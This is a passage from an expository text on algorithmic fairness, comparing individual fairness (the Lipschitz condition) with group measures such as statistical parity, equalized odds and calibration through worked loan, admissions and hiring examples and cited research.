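The ratio between two rates can also be large when the difference is small. If each applicant's chance is a tenth of her score, the rates are 2.5% and 6.5%. The gap is 4 percentage points, but members of T are still 2.6 times as likely to get a loan, as they were when the chances equaled the scores. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* describes one test that finds disparate impact when the disadvantaged group's rate is at most 80% of the other group's. The bank would fail this test no matter how far it scaled the chances down.

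Dwork and colleagues also consider measuring differences in treatment as ratios. Two people at distance 0.5 may then differ in their chance of any outcome by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. This version no longer allows the rule "chance equals score", because someone with a score of 0 would have no chance while someone with a score of 0.5 would have one. The earthmover distance is still an upper limit on the gap, but Dwork and colleagues left open how large the gap can become.

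### What a large gap can prove

If the gap between two groups exceeds the earthmover distance, at least one pair of people must have chances that differ by more than the metric allows. An auditor can find such a pair in the pairing used in the proof, the one with the smallest average distance, because the average difference in chances there is larger than the average distance. The bank's original cutoff, for example, produced a gap of 33 points, while the distance allows only 17. An auditor who knew only the two approval rates and the groups' scores could conclude that the cutoff was individually unfair.

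A gap below the limit does not prove that a bank treats similar people similarly. In the three-score example, a bank that accepts only people with a score of 1 approves 10% of S and 50% of T. The gap of 40 points is within the theorem's limit. But applicants with scores of 0.5 and 1 have approval chances of 0 and 1, a difference of 1, even though their scores are only 0.5 apart.

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, offer another way to see why the distance matters. They describe both kinds of fairness as stability under different changes. Individual fairness requires a person's result to change little when the person's features change little. Statistical parity requires the overall acceptance rate to stay the same when the mix of groups in the population changes. If a fraction π of the population belongs to T and the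 rest to S, the overall rate is

rate(S) + π · [rate(T) − rate(S)],

which is constant only if the two rates are equal. With chances equal to scores, the overall rate in the example rises from 25% in a population made up entirely of S to 65% in one made up entirely of T. Replacing S with T has the same effect on the rate as moving the average person 0.4 along the metric. A rule that responds little to small movements can still respond strongly to this one.

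The same reasoning extends to some measures of error. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) finds that when the groups are close, individual fairness helps to achieve approximate accuracy parity, which requires predictions to be equally accurate for each group.

### Cutoffs and the threshold effect

Banks, schools and courts often use a hard cutoff, and the theorem does not apply to most such rules. Suppose that everyone in S scores 0.49 and everyone in T scores 0.51. The earthmover distance is 0.02, so a rule that satisfies the Lipschitz condition can produce a gap of at most 2 percentage points. A cutoff at 0.5 rejects all of S and accepts all of T, which is a gap of 100 points.

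*Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) examines this *threshold effect* in a method that Hardt and colleagues proposed for equalizing error rates. The method gives each group two thresholds. Applicants below the lower threshold are refused a loan, those above the upper one get it, and those in between get it with a fixed probability. When the method is applied to credit scores, white applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both have a 50% chance of a loan, although the applicant with 25 is 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25.

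The threshold violates the Lipschitz condition, which requires a finite cap on the difference in two applicants' chances divided by the difference in their scores. As two applicants approach the threshold from opposite sides, the difference in their scores shrinks toward zero while the difference in their chances stays at 0.5, so the ratio grows without limit. Small and colleagues add the practical objection that scores contain measurement errors and human mistakes, and near a threshold a trivial error can decide the outcome.

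A cutoff still satisfies the condition if everyone above it is at least a distance of 1 from everyone below it. This can happen when the metric divides people into distant tiers, as in a loan example from Dwork and colleagues, but it rarely happens when the cutoff is on a finely graded score.

A score that changes smoothly with an applicant's features does not solve the problem. If a scoring system gives two similar applicants the scores 0.49 and 0.51 with certainty, a bank can tell them apart every time, and a cutoff at 0.5 gives them opposite decisions. In the credit card example, later steps could not undo the network's fairness because similar treatment meant similar chances in a lottery, not similar scores. Similar visitors have similar chances of landing in each segment, so they also have similar chances of each card, even if the company treats two segments very differently.

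Small and colleagues replace the flat lottery with a curve, so an applicant's chance of a loan rises continuously from 0 at the lower threshold to 1 at the upper one. They test several curves on TransUnion credit scores from 2003. For white applicants, accuracy was 82.42% with the flat lottery and 82.44% with a curve made of straight-line segments, and error rates remained nearly equal across races. The chance of a loan now rises by at most 4.4 percentage points for each point of credit score, instead of jumping by 50 at a threshold.

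That is a finite limit but not a strict one. If a difference of 100 score points counts as a distance of 1, the basic Lipschitz condition allows a rise of only 1 percentage point per score point. For a rule that changes up to L times as fast, the pairing proof gives a weaker bound:

gap ≤ L · EM(S, T).

With L = 4.4 and groups 10 score points apart, the limit would be 44 percentage points. A hard cutoff has no finite L, so the theorem doesn't limit the gap it can produce.

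Even this weaker bound does not apply directly to the curves, because each race has its own curve. Small and colleagues assume that people of different races are too far apart to count as similar, so a black and a white applicant with the same score may have different chances. Their smoothness requirement protects against arbitrary differences between applicants of the same race. The similar error rates across races come from the choice of thresholds and lottery chances.

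### A bound without a similarity metric

A more recent result needs neither a similarity metric nor smoothness. In *FairBED*, Hedman, Alger and colleagues (2026) study how to choose which data to collect so that models trained on it will be fair. They first decide which information about a person is admissible for prediction. For individual fairness, they require that group membership add nothing to a prediction once the admissible information is known.

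Hedman and colleagues prove that the gap in average predictions between two groups cannot exceed the total variation distance between the groups' admissible information. If q₁(v) and q₀(v) are the shares of each group with admissible information v, then

gap ≤ ½ Σᵥ |q₁(v) − q₀(v)|.

The proof works by finding the rule that would produce the largest gap. Each profile adds to the gap its chance of acceptance times the difference between its shares in the two groups. The gap is therefore largest when a bank accepts everyone whose profile is more common in the first group and rejects everyone else. The bound is the sum of the differences for the accepted profiles.

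For the 24 bank applicants, the bound is 33 points, since two thirds of the men and one third of the women have the high score. The bank's cutoff produces a gap of exactly that size. The earthmover theorem gives a lower limit of 17 points, but only for rules that satisfy the Lipschitz condition. If all distances are at most 1 and people with the same profile are at distance 0, the earthmover limit is never higher than the first bound. This is because a plan can leave the overlapping parts of the groups in place and move everyone else by at most 1, so the average distance moved cannot exceed the total variation distance. For the bank's applicants, requiring the rule to treat similar people similarly, and not just identical people identically, lowers the limit on the gap from 33 to 17 points.

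Hedman and colleagues note that their limit holds for any predictor that ignores group membership. Their requirement on the data also protects against users who know a person's group, since knowing it would not change the best prediction. The guarantee assumes that the people the model later assesses have profiles within the range the designers checked.

How useful the bound is depends on which information is admissible. Adding a variable can never bring the groups closer together, and it may push them much further apart. If a bank admits applicants' postcodes and the groups live in entirely separate neighborhoods, the limit rises to 100 points. If no information is admissible, everyone receives the same prediction and the gap disappears. Hedman and colleagues therefore advise leaving out proxies for the protected attribute.

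Their tests show that the individual requirement may do little to reduce the gap between groups. In one test, models predicted whether students would graduate, with gender as the protected attribute. Compared with random data collection, a mild version of the method cut the direct effect of gender on predictions by a third, from 0.029 to 0.019, but the gap between the genders stayed at 0.166. The part of the gap that came through the students' other features remained. A much stronger version cut the direct effect to 0.014 and the gap to 0.120, but accuracy fell from 81.9% to 71.7%.

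### What it costs to close the gap

A bank whose groups are far apart may still want to approve them at equal rates. Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, ask when the best way to achieve statistical parity also satisfies an individual fairness constraint. They consider only the best way because a constant prediction would trivially satisfy both standards.

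The method starts with a model's finished predictions and adjusts them until every group has the same distribution of predictions. The best adjustment is the one with the smallest average squared change. The adjustment may use group membership, and each group's predictions must vary continuously, with no cluster of people at exactly the same value. The original prediction is the measure of similarity, so two people are alike if the model predicted the same result for them.

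Xu and Strohmer illustrate the method with predicted college grades. If there are as many men as women, the best adjustment ranks students within their own sex and gives everyone at a given percentile the average of the male and female predictions at that percentile. If men's predictions average 3.0 and women's 3.2, with the same bell-shaped spread, the adjustment raises every man's prediction by 0.1 and lowers every woman's by 0.1. A man and a woman who both had a prediction of 3.1 end up with 3.2 and 3.0, respectively.

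These two students were at distance 0, so the Lipschitz condition allows no difference between their predictions, however large the constant L is. Xu and Strohmer prove that if the adjustment covers every possible prediction in every group, this conflict arises unless the original predictions already satisfy parity. Going only partway toward parity causes the same conflict on a smaller scale. Adding random noise to the adjusted predictions does not help either if the noise has the same distribution for both students.

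The result changes if the constraint tolerates small differences between identical people. Xu and Strohmer use a looser standard under which people whose original predictions are less than ε apart must receive results less than δ apart. They show that the best adjustment is compatible with this standard if it moves nobody's prediction by more than

(δ − ε) / 2.

This is because two people who start at most ε apart end up at most δ apart, even if each moves by this amount in opposite directions. In the grades example, nobody moves by more than 0.1, so full parity is compatible with an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 0.3. If δ is only 0.2, the largest permitted movement is 0.05, and the college can go halfway to parity, with average predictions of 3.05 for men and 3.15 for women. Xu and Strohmer prove in general that predictions can move at least part of the way toward parity whenever δ exceeds ε.

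The earthmover distance also shows how much individual fairness is lost in reaching parity. The men's and women's predictions are 0.2 apart, and after the adjustment a man and a woman with identical original predictions are also 0.2 apart. When groups are close, the best adjustment can make their results equal with little harm to individual fairness, but when they are far apart, the looser standard has to allow large differences between similar people.

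On real data, the guarantee may be too conservative to be useful. Xu and Strohmer tested it on 20,454 law students, comparing white with non-white students. For predictions from linear regression, they estimated that the largest adjustment could be as high as 0.959 on the scale of the predicted grade average. Guaranteeing full parity would therefore require δ to exceed ε by about 1.92. Their estimate is an upper limit based on the most extreme prediction, so most students' predictions would probably change much less. The adjustment might therefore satisfy a stricter standard than the formula guarantees.

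Dwork and colleagues propose a different compromise, which keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group and relaxes it between groups. They assign each member of S a lottery over members of T, choosing the lotteries so that the total distance is small and similar members of S get similar lotteries. Each member of S then receives the average treatment of the people in their lottery. The bank can bring the result as close to statistical parity as it wants. The rule may treat a member of S and a member of T more differently than the Lipschitz condition permits, but the excess, averaged over S, is no larger than the average distance in the matching.

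*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* summarizes an experiment by Zhou that is consistent with this relationship between distance and the loss of individual fairness. Zhou applied a method for equalizing group outcomes to census data on whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. Individual fairness fell further when the earthmover distance between the groups' features was larger. For the same distance, it was also more likely to fall when the groups differed in their averages than when they differed in their spread.

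## Cases in which individual fairness holds and group disparities remain

Under the earthmover theorem, outcomes can differ widely between groups that are far apart on the similarity metric. Dwork and colleagues give an example of a lender that treats similar people alike and still withholds its better loan offer from most members of a minority.

### Two tiers of borrowers

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people belong to a minority S and the other 900 to T. The metric divides people into two tiers by credit score. Two people in the same tier are at distance 0, and two in different tiers are at distance 1.

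| Tier | Members of S | Members of T | Loan offer shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 810 | Better terms |
| Low | 90 | 90 | Worse terms |

Only people in the high tier, 10% of S and 90% of T, see the better offer. Individual fairness holds because everyone in a tier gets the same offer and the Lipschitz condition allows any difference between the tiers. Statistical parity fails by 80 percentage points. The groups are 0.8 apart, so no individually fair rule could produce a larger gap.

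As with the bank's two scores, the gap disappears only if both tiers get the same treatment. Dwork and colleagues trace this to the 90 members of T in the low tier. To raise the rate in S to that of T, the lender has to treat most of S like the high tier. It must then treat these 90 people the same way, so it ends up ignoring creditworthiness altogether.

If the tiers reflect ability to repay, the lender's rule is individually fair and the gap remains. Someone who holds that individual fairness guarantees group fairness could dispute the metric, as in the case of the underpaid women. If many members of S have low credit scores only because banks refused them credit in the past, they belong close to the high tier, and the rule breaks the Lipschitz condition. But this changes the example, because the tiers would no longer reflect ability to repay. The same person could also require equalized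 odds instead of statistical parity. The rule satisfies equalized odds if the high tier contains exactly the people who would repay.

In a variant of the example, a vendor wants to get rid of customers from S, so it replaces the worse loan offer with a hostile message that drives people away. All 180 people in the low tier see the message, and half of them belong to T. The vendor loses 90% of S but only 10% of T, and the share of S among its customers falls from 10% to 1.2%. Individual fairness still holds because the vendor treats everyone in a tier alike. The gap in who sees the better offer also stays at 80 points, so neither measure reflects the change from a loan offer to a hostile message.

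Dwork and colleagues say their condition prevents abuses such as cutting off a part of the population in which a protected group is overrepresented. The variant shows that the condition prevents this only if the metric places that part of the population close to everyone else.

The defender has a better reply here, because a similarity metric applies to a particular decision. Credit scores are relevant to the terms of a loan but not to who deserves an insult. In deciding whom to insult, all 1,000 people are at distance 0, so the vendor violates individual fairness by treating them differently. In practice, however, a regulator who approves the sorting of customers into tiers may never see the messages that the vendor later attaches to those tiers.

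### Changing scores to hurt one group

The two-tier example has a gap from the start. Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, shows how someone could create a gap where none existed without violating individual fairness. The method works because the Lipschitz condition limits how far apart two people's scores may be but allows them to move closer together. An individually fair score therefore stays individually fair after any change that does not increase the distance between any two people's scores.

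This freedom allows a *local contraction* to be used against a group whose scores cluster in a certain range. The contraction gives everyone in that range its lowest score and lowers all scores above the range by the width of the range. A *folding map* reverses the order of the scores within the range and lowers the scores above it by twice the width.

In the following invented example, each group has ten applicants. A score is an applicant's chance of getting a loan, and the distance between two applicants is the difference between their original scores. The manipulated range runs from 0.2 to 0.6. Every score in the last column includes an added 0.2 so that none is negative.

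| Original score | Applicants in A | Applicants in B | After contraction | After folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Both groups start with an average of 0.58, so statistical parity holds. After the contraction, the averages are 0.24 in A and 0.33 in B, a gap of 9 points. After the folding, they are 0.10 and 0.28, a gap of 18 points. Individual fairness holds throughout because no two applicants are further apart than they were at the start.

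Räz proves that a contraction always lowers A's average at least as much as B's if, at every score in the range, the share of A is at least as large as the share of B, and the same share of each group lies above the range. The difference comes from the people inside the range. Here they lose 0.3 each and make up 60% of A and 30% of B, so A's average falls by 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.09 more than B's, and folding doubles this difference.

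These results are consistent with the earthmover theorem. The two groups start with the same average score, but the earthmover distance between their score distributions is 0.24, so an individually fair rule could produce a gap of up to 24 points. Equal averages don't protect against this kind of manipulation the way similar distributions do.

Folding also harms some members of a group relative to others. In the table, applicants who started at 0.1 end up ahead of those who started at 0.5 or 0.7. Dwork and colleagues expected their condition to prevent the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a firm picks weak members of a group and later uses their poor results as evidence against the whole group. Räz points out that folding makes this possible again by ranking weaker members of a group above stronger ones. The condition was supposed to protect subgroups that group measures overlook, but it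 does not protect people whose scores fall in a range that someone wants to target.

A defender of individual fairness can answer that a bank would lose money by distorting its scores in this way, and that a simple check of the ranking would reveal a folding map. Contractions are harder to dismiss because they never put a lower score ahead of a higher one and, as Räz notes, may arise innocently, for example when a company sorts its risk scores into bins. A defender could also strengthen the condition so that distances between scores may not shrink either. A bank could then only shift the whole scale or reverse it, and groups with equal averages would still have equal averages. But this is a different standard from individual fairness, and it would also preserve any existing gap between groups.

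### When the metric rules out nothing

Räz also examines what happens if the bank chooses the features and the metric. Suppose the distance is 0 between people with identical records and 1 between all others, and each record contains something unique to the person, such as a fingerprint or a DNA sequence. The distance between any two people is then 1, and every rule satisfies the Lipschitz condition. The bank could approve all men and refuse all women and still satisfy individual fairness, although it would violate statistical parity by 100 percentage points.

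No sensible regulator would accept this metric, and Räz grants that individual fairness requires choosing a good one. But the problem is a matter of degree, because the more weight a metric gives to features that distinguish people, the fewer rules the condition excludes. At the opposite extreme, if the records contain nothing that distinguishes people, everyone is at distance 0. Individual fairness then implies group fairness, but only because the bank has to treat everyone the same.

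Räz considers a standard based on true outcomes, called *absolute individual fairness*, which requires the same predictions for any two people whose true outcomes have the same probabilities. For example, two applicants who are equally likely to repay a loan would have to receive the same distribution of scores. But if the bank's records are detailed, hardly any two applicants have exactly the same probability of repaying, so the standard again excludes very little.

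### Fair decisions that combine into an unfair whole

Each of these examples involves a single decision, but people usually face several. A job seeker has to see an advertisement, get an interview and beat the other candidates. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) studies whether a system made of individually fair parts is itself individually fair.

Group disparities can remain when advertisers compete for the same space on a web page. In an invented example, an employer bids to show a job advertisement to 80% of qualified people, regardless of sex. A seller of household goods bids for 50% of women and 10% of men, because more of the women want its products. Each advertiser treats people alike if they are alike for its own purposes. But the seller outbids the employer, so the employer reaches only people for whom the seller does not bid. Qualified women therefore have a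 40% chance (0.5 × 0.8) of seeing the job advertisement, and qualified men have a 72% chance (0.9 × 0.8). The gap is 32 percentage points, although the employer considers these men and women equally suitable.

Dwork and Ilvento cite a study by Lambrecht and Tucker, which found that ads for science and technology careers reached men and women unequally even though the advertiser intended the ads to be gender-neutral. High demand for the attention of some groups can cause such results.

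The employer might respond by bidding more for women until the overall rates for men and women match. Dwork and Ilvento warn that this could hide the problem. If the seller bids most for new mothers, the employer will equalize the rates by reaching more women without children, while still failing to reach the mothers. The employer may not even be allowed to record who is a parent.

A more reliable solution is to choose the advertiser by lottery before considering the user, then apply only that advertiser's rule. If each advertiser has a 50% chance of being chosen, 40% of qualified men and 40% of qualified women see the job advertisement. The men's rate here falls by 32 percentage points, while the women's rate doesn't change. Dwork and Ilvento acknowledge that the method reduces the total number of advertisements shown.

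Repeated decisions of the same kind can also widen small differences. Suppose that one student has a 10% chance of admission at each of five colleges and another has a 20% chance. They are 0.1 apart on the metric, so every college is individually fair. But their chances of getting into at least one college are 41% and 67%, a difference of 26 points. Two groups, one made up of students like the first and the other of students like the second, would differ by the same amount. With many more colleges the difference would shrink again, because both students would almost certainly get in somewhere.

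Limited places can also produce a group disparity, because one person's success ends the chances of everyone who comes later. Suppose that four equally qualified people apply for one job, and the employer considers them in turn, giving each a 50% chance of being hired until the job is filled. If two men hear of the opening from friends at the firm and apply first, their chances of getting the job are 50% and 25%, while the two women who apply after them have chances of 12.5% and 6.25%. The averages are about 38% for the men and 9% for the women, although the employer applies the same rule to each person it considers.

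Dwork and Ilvento show that an employer who knows all the applicants can avoid this by considering them in random order. No procedure guarantees fairness if someone else can manipulate the order in which applicants arrive and the employer does not know how many there will be. *Fair and Useful Cohort Selection* notes that choosing k of n candidates at random is always fair, because everyone has the same k/n chance. Selecting good candidates while staying fair is harder.

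### Teams and promotions

Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, study decisions made in stages, where later stages consider only the people selected earlier. In their main example, a company hires a team and later promotes its best member. Group disparities can arise even if each stage treats individuals alike. Suppose that a firm divides its applicants into a team of men and a team of women, hires one team by coin toss, and promotes everyone if it hired the men. All applicants have the same chance of being hired, and the firm treats all members of the hired team alike, but each man has a 50% chance of promotion and each woman has none.

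More realistic policies have milder effects. The table shows four of the ten employees in an example from the paper. The promotion policy favors the best people on each team as strongly as the within-team Lipschitz condition allows. Under the bonus policy, a better team earns a larger bonus, which its members share equally.

| Employee | Team | Qualification | Chance of promotion | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
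| Alice | 1 | 0.8 | 35% | 60 |
| Bob | 1 | 0.7 | 25% | 60 |
| Frank | 2 | 0.8 | 57% | 40 |
| George | 2 | 0.6 | 36% | 40 |

Alice and Frank are equally qualified, but Frank's chance of promotion is 22 percentage points higher because Alice has stronger colleagues. George is less qualified than Alice, yet his chance is also slightly better than hers. If the company pays bonuses instead, Alice does better than Frank.

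Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan show how such differences between teams can become differences between groups. They assume that a minority and a majority have the same distribution of talent. A company that has struggled to keep minority employees might place its most talented minority hires together so that they can support one another, and spread talented members of the majority across the other teams. The minority hires are then in Alice's position and win fewer promotions. If the company instead makes each of them the only strong member of a team, they are in Frank's position, with good chances of promotion but lower bonuses. A hostile company could pair nearly every minority employee with a more talented colleague from the majority, so that the minority employees are almost never the best on their team.

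The proposed solution is to give similar people similar chances of working with each kind of team, so that later decisions cannot treat them differently because of their colleagues. The company needs to know in advance which kinds of pay policy might follow, but it does not have to choose one yet.

### Whether the implication survives

However, these combined systems are not individually fair. Equally qualified people have different chances of seeing the job advertisement or winning promotion, so the whole system violates the Lipschitz condition even though each part satisfies it. In the team example, the groups have the same distribution of talent, so the earthmover distance between them is zero. An individually fair system would promote them at equal rates, so the gap in promotion rates proves that the company's system is unfair to individuals.

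Group disparities can also appear when individually fair decisions are combined. Dwork and Ilvento describe two groups that apply twice for the same kind of opportunity. Everyone in group B has a 75% chance each time. In group A, half have a 100% chance and half have a 50% chance, so the average is also 75%. The chance of at least one success is 93.75% for everyone in B. In A it is 100% for one half and 75% for the other, an average of 87.5%. Parity held for each application but fails by 6.25 points for the two combined. If each application satisfied the Lipschitz condition, the combination does too, because any two people's chances are at least as close together as before.

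Dwork and Ilvento regard this failure of parity as a technicality. The gap is small, and a decision-maker could remove it only by ignoring real differences among the members of A. But even a small gap is a counterexample to the claim that individual fairness guarantees group fairness, and a defender of that claim cannot attribute this gap to fair components that are unfair in combination.

Judging the whole system may also be impossible in practice. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audits the seven-stage hiring process of Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency. The auditors had no data on what employers did with the candidates the agency shortlisted, and for some stages the agency did not record who was excluded. The agency could check parts of the process for fairness, but neither it nor the auditors could follow applicants from beginning to end.

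Group fairness measures have the same problem. *From Models to Systems* (2024) describes earlier work in which each model in a pipeline was fair on its own, but the pipeline's final results violated equal opportunity. An auditor who tests each stage separately can therefore miss a disparity, whether she tests for individual or group fairness.

### Treating everyone equally badly

Fleisher uses a different kind of example to argue that individual fairness is not enough for fairness. In *Universal Rejection*, a college admissions system recommends rejecting every applicant. Fleisher argues that applicants who could have succeeded in college can still rightly complain of unfairness.

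The rule in this example treats everyone the same, so it satisfies individual fairness, statistical parity and equalized odds. The example therefore does not count against the claim that individual fairness guarantees group fairness. If the outcome is unfair, then fairness requires more than these three criteria.

In *High Risk*, an individually fair system scores people on their risk of reoffending. Its makers then raise everyone's score by the same large amount for no reason. The differences between people's scores stay the same, so the system remains individually fair. The difference between any two groups' average scores also stays the same, so the change neither creates nor removes a disparity. However, the scores are no longer calibrated. If people with a score of 0.25 reoffend 25% of the time and the makers add 0.2, their new score of 0.45 is too high in every group.

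Fleisher constructs such cases by taking an individually fair system and making everyone worse off by an equal and arbitrary amount. One could object that the result is harmful or irrational but not unfair, because nobody does worse than anyone else. Räz similarly notes that neither of Fleisher's cases need be discrimination, since no group falls behind another. Local contractions and folding maps, by contrast, can put one group at a disadvantage.

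Another of Fleisher's objections to individual fairness concerns proposals to learn the similarity metric from human judges. Averaging many judgments removes random errors, but it does not remove a prejudice that most of the judges share. A metric learned this way could place equally able men and women far apart, and an individually fair rule could then favor the men. Group measures might reveal the bias, so Fleisher recommends using group and individual measures together and treating individual fairness as evidence that other findings can override.

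A comparison of two universities supports Fleisher's point that any metric depends on earlier moral judgments. One university's system favors white applicants because racism on campus makes black students less likely to succeed there. The other adds points to black applicants' test scores to make up for unequal access to preparation, so that a black applicant with 1250 points counts as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Either system is individually fair under a suitably chosen metric. If we accept the first university's metric, that university, unlike Universal Rejection, is a counterexample to the claim that individual fairness guarantees group fairness, because it admits white applicants at a higher rate. A defender of the claim has to reject that metric on moral grounds, since the Lipschitz condition does not rule it out.

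The last objection is that some values have no common scale. An admissions committee can't decide between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire then retakes a test and gains 20 points, but the committee still can't decide. Fleisher infers that the distance between Bridget and Claire is almost zero with either score. Yet the committee clearly prefers Claire with the higher score to Claire with the lower one, so Fleisher puts a larger distance between those two versions of her. These distances violate the triangle inequality, so no metric can represent the committee's judgments.

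The inference from indecision to similarity is the argument's weak point. Bridget and Claire may be hard to rank because they are so different. A metric could place them far apart, and the Lipschitz condition would still allow the college to give them equal chances.

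## Unequal qualification and what fairness to individuals then implies

A college may struggle to compare charity work with science prizes, but a bank mostly cares whether an applicant will repay. This suggests a simple standard of individual fairness, under which the bank should treat each applicant as her qualification deserves. Two applicants are then at distance 0 if both would repay or both would default, and at distance 1 if only one would repay.

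### When the bank knows who is qualified

Suppose groups T and S have 100 applicants each, and 60 people in T and 30 in S would repay a loan. A bank with perfect foresight approves exactly these people.

| | Group T | Group S |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Approved | 60 | 30 |
| Acceptance rate | 60% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% |

Individual fairness holds because every applicant gets the decision she deserves. Equalized odds also holds, but statistical parity fails by 30 percentage points. Whether individual fairness guarantees group fairness therefore depends on how group fairness is measured.

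This is true of every rule that satisfies the Lipschitz condition under this metric, including rules that use lotteries. All applicants who would repay must have the same chance of acceptance, a, and all who would default must have the same chance, b. The true positive rate is then a in both groups and the false positive rate is b in both, so equalized odds holds. The acceptance rates are 0.6a + 0.4b in T and 0.3a + 0.7b in S, which differ by 0.3(a − b). To close that gap, the bank would have to set a equal to b and ignore qualification.

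If the bank has money for only 45 loans, it can draw lots among the 90 qualified applicants. Each has a 50% chance, so on average 30 loans go to T and 15 to S. The true positive rates are still equal, and the gap in acceptance rates shrinks to 15 points. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) applies the same two requirements to college admissions. Qualified candidates must come before unqualified ones, and equally qualified candidates must have the same admission rate in every group. In its model, only one deterministic rule is efficient and meets both requirements.

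### When qualification is measured imperfectly

Real banks have to estimate who will repay, and two people who would both repay may have very different records. Equal true positive rates are then no longer certain, but the earthmover theorem can still limit the difference between them. Let S₁ and T₁ be the distributions of profiles among the qualified members of each group. For any rule that satisfies the Lipschitz condition,

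|TPR(S) − TPR(T)| ≤ EM(S₁, T₁),

where TPR is the true positive rate. This is a direct corollary of the theorem, which holds for any two sets of people and so also for the qualified members of two groups. Applied to the unqualified members, it limits the difference in false positive rates.

Among the 24 bank applicants, the share with the high score differs by 26 percentage points between creditworthy men and creditworthy women. The two scores are 0.5 apart, so the earthmover distance between the two groups is about 0.13. An individually fair rule therefore cannot produce a gap in true positive rates of more than 13 points. The lottery in which each applicant's chance equals their score reaches this limit, and the cutoff exceeds it by producing a gap of 26 points.

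The bound is useful only if qualified people in both groups have similar records. Two groups can have identical scores overall even though the scores of their qualified members differ. Suppose groups S and T each have ten job applicants, five with a score of 0.75 and five with 0.25, and five people in each group are qualified. In T, four of the five qualified people have the high score, but in S only two do, because the score measures ability less well in S. Any rule that uses only the score accepts both groups at the same rate. But if each applicant's chance of acceptance equals her score, qualified members of T have an average chance of 65% and qualified members of S only 45%.

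Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) note in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that the same feature can predict an outcome better in one group than in another. If the outcomes in the data are accurate, a separate model for each group can correct for this, but then the decision-maker has to use group membership.

Error rates can differ between groups even if every score is exactly right. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) imagines people who each get a random coin and then go to one of two rooms at random. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads, and the natural rule is to predict heads if the label is above 0.5. The table assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate, and it also includes a lottery that predicts heads with a probability equal to the label.

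| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Cutoff: predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| Cutoff: true positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| Cutoff: false positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Lottery: predicted heads | 50% | 50% |
| Lottery: true positive rate | 69% | 52% |
| Lottery: false positive rate | 31% | 48% |

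The lottery satisfies the Lipschitz condition if the distance between two people is the difference between their labels. It produces statistical parity but not equalized odds, the reverse of the result for the bank with perfect foresight. Hedden concludes that neither equal error rates nor statistical parity is necessary for fairness, because nobody in either room has reason to complain.

Corbett-Davies and Goel attribute such differences to *infra-marginality*. An error rate is an average over everyone in a group, including people far from the cutoff. Room A contains mostly clear cases and room B mostly close ones, so the same cutoff produces more mistakes in room B. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) similarly reports that a single cutoff leads to different detention and false positive rates in two simulated populations with equal average risk. Corbett-Davies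 and Goel warn that equalizing the error rates often means overstating the risk of safe people in one group and understating the risk of dangerous people in another. They would rather make the risk estimates as accurate as possible and then treat equally risky people alike.

Coins are much simpler than people. *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness* (Stewart 2024) quotes a reply by Di Bello and Gong, who accept that unequal error rates may be fair when scores match the true risks exactly, but argue that they may be unfair otherwise. Hedden also grants that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness. Even if both points are right, a single fair rule with unequal error rates is enough to refute the claim that individual fairness guarantees equalized odds.

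### Why a constant score cannot be calibrated

If a bank gives every applicant in T and S the same score, the Lipschitz condition, statistical parity and equalized odds all hold, but calibration within each group fails. The repayment rate is 0.6 in T and 0.3 in S, and no single score can match both. A score of 0.45 matches the overall rate for the 200 applicants, but it is 0.15 too low for T and 0.15 too high for S.

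A bank that knows only its applicants' group has no better option if it must ignore group membership. Hedden describes a version of the coin example in which the coins are unlabeled, and all coins in one room land heads 10% of the time and all coins in the other 30%. Only a score that depends on the room can be calibrated. Hedden would rather give up blindness to group membership than calibration.

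The earthmover theorem extends this conflict to scores that vary. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) show in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that if a score is calibrated, its average in each group equals the group's base rate. The Lipschitz condition limits the difference between these averages to the earthmover distance between the groups. So if the base rates differ by more than this distance, no individually fair score can be calibrated in both groups. For example, if a metric put T and S only 0.2 apart, any calibrated score would violate the Lipschitz condition, because its averages would have to differ by 0.3.

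American courts face this conflict when they predict violent crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that when a man and a woman have similar criminal records, the woman is usually less likely to commit a violent crime later. If only criminal history counts toward similarity, such men and women must get the same score, which overstates the women's risk. To avoid this, Wisconsin uses separate risk assessment tools for men and women.

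### Never favoring the less qualified

Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, propose a version of individual fairness based on merit. A bank may favor one applicant over another only if she is better qualified. If πᵢ is applicant i's chance of a loan and qᵢ is her quality, such as her true chance of repaying, then

πᵢ > πⱼ only if qᵢ > qⱼ.

Equally qualified applicants must therefore have equal chances, as the Lipschitz condition also requires if the distance between them is 0. The two standards differ for applicants who are not equally qualified. The merit rule forbids a bank from preferring worse applicants, while the Lipschitz condition allows it to do so through a lottery in which each person's chance is 1 minus her score. Unlike the Lipschitz condition, the merit rule doesn't limit how much a bank may reward a small advantage, so always choosing the best applicant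 satisfies it.

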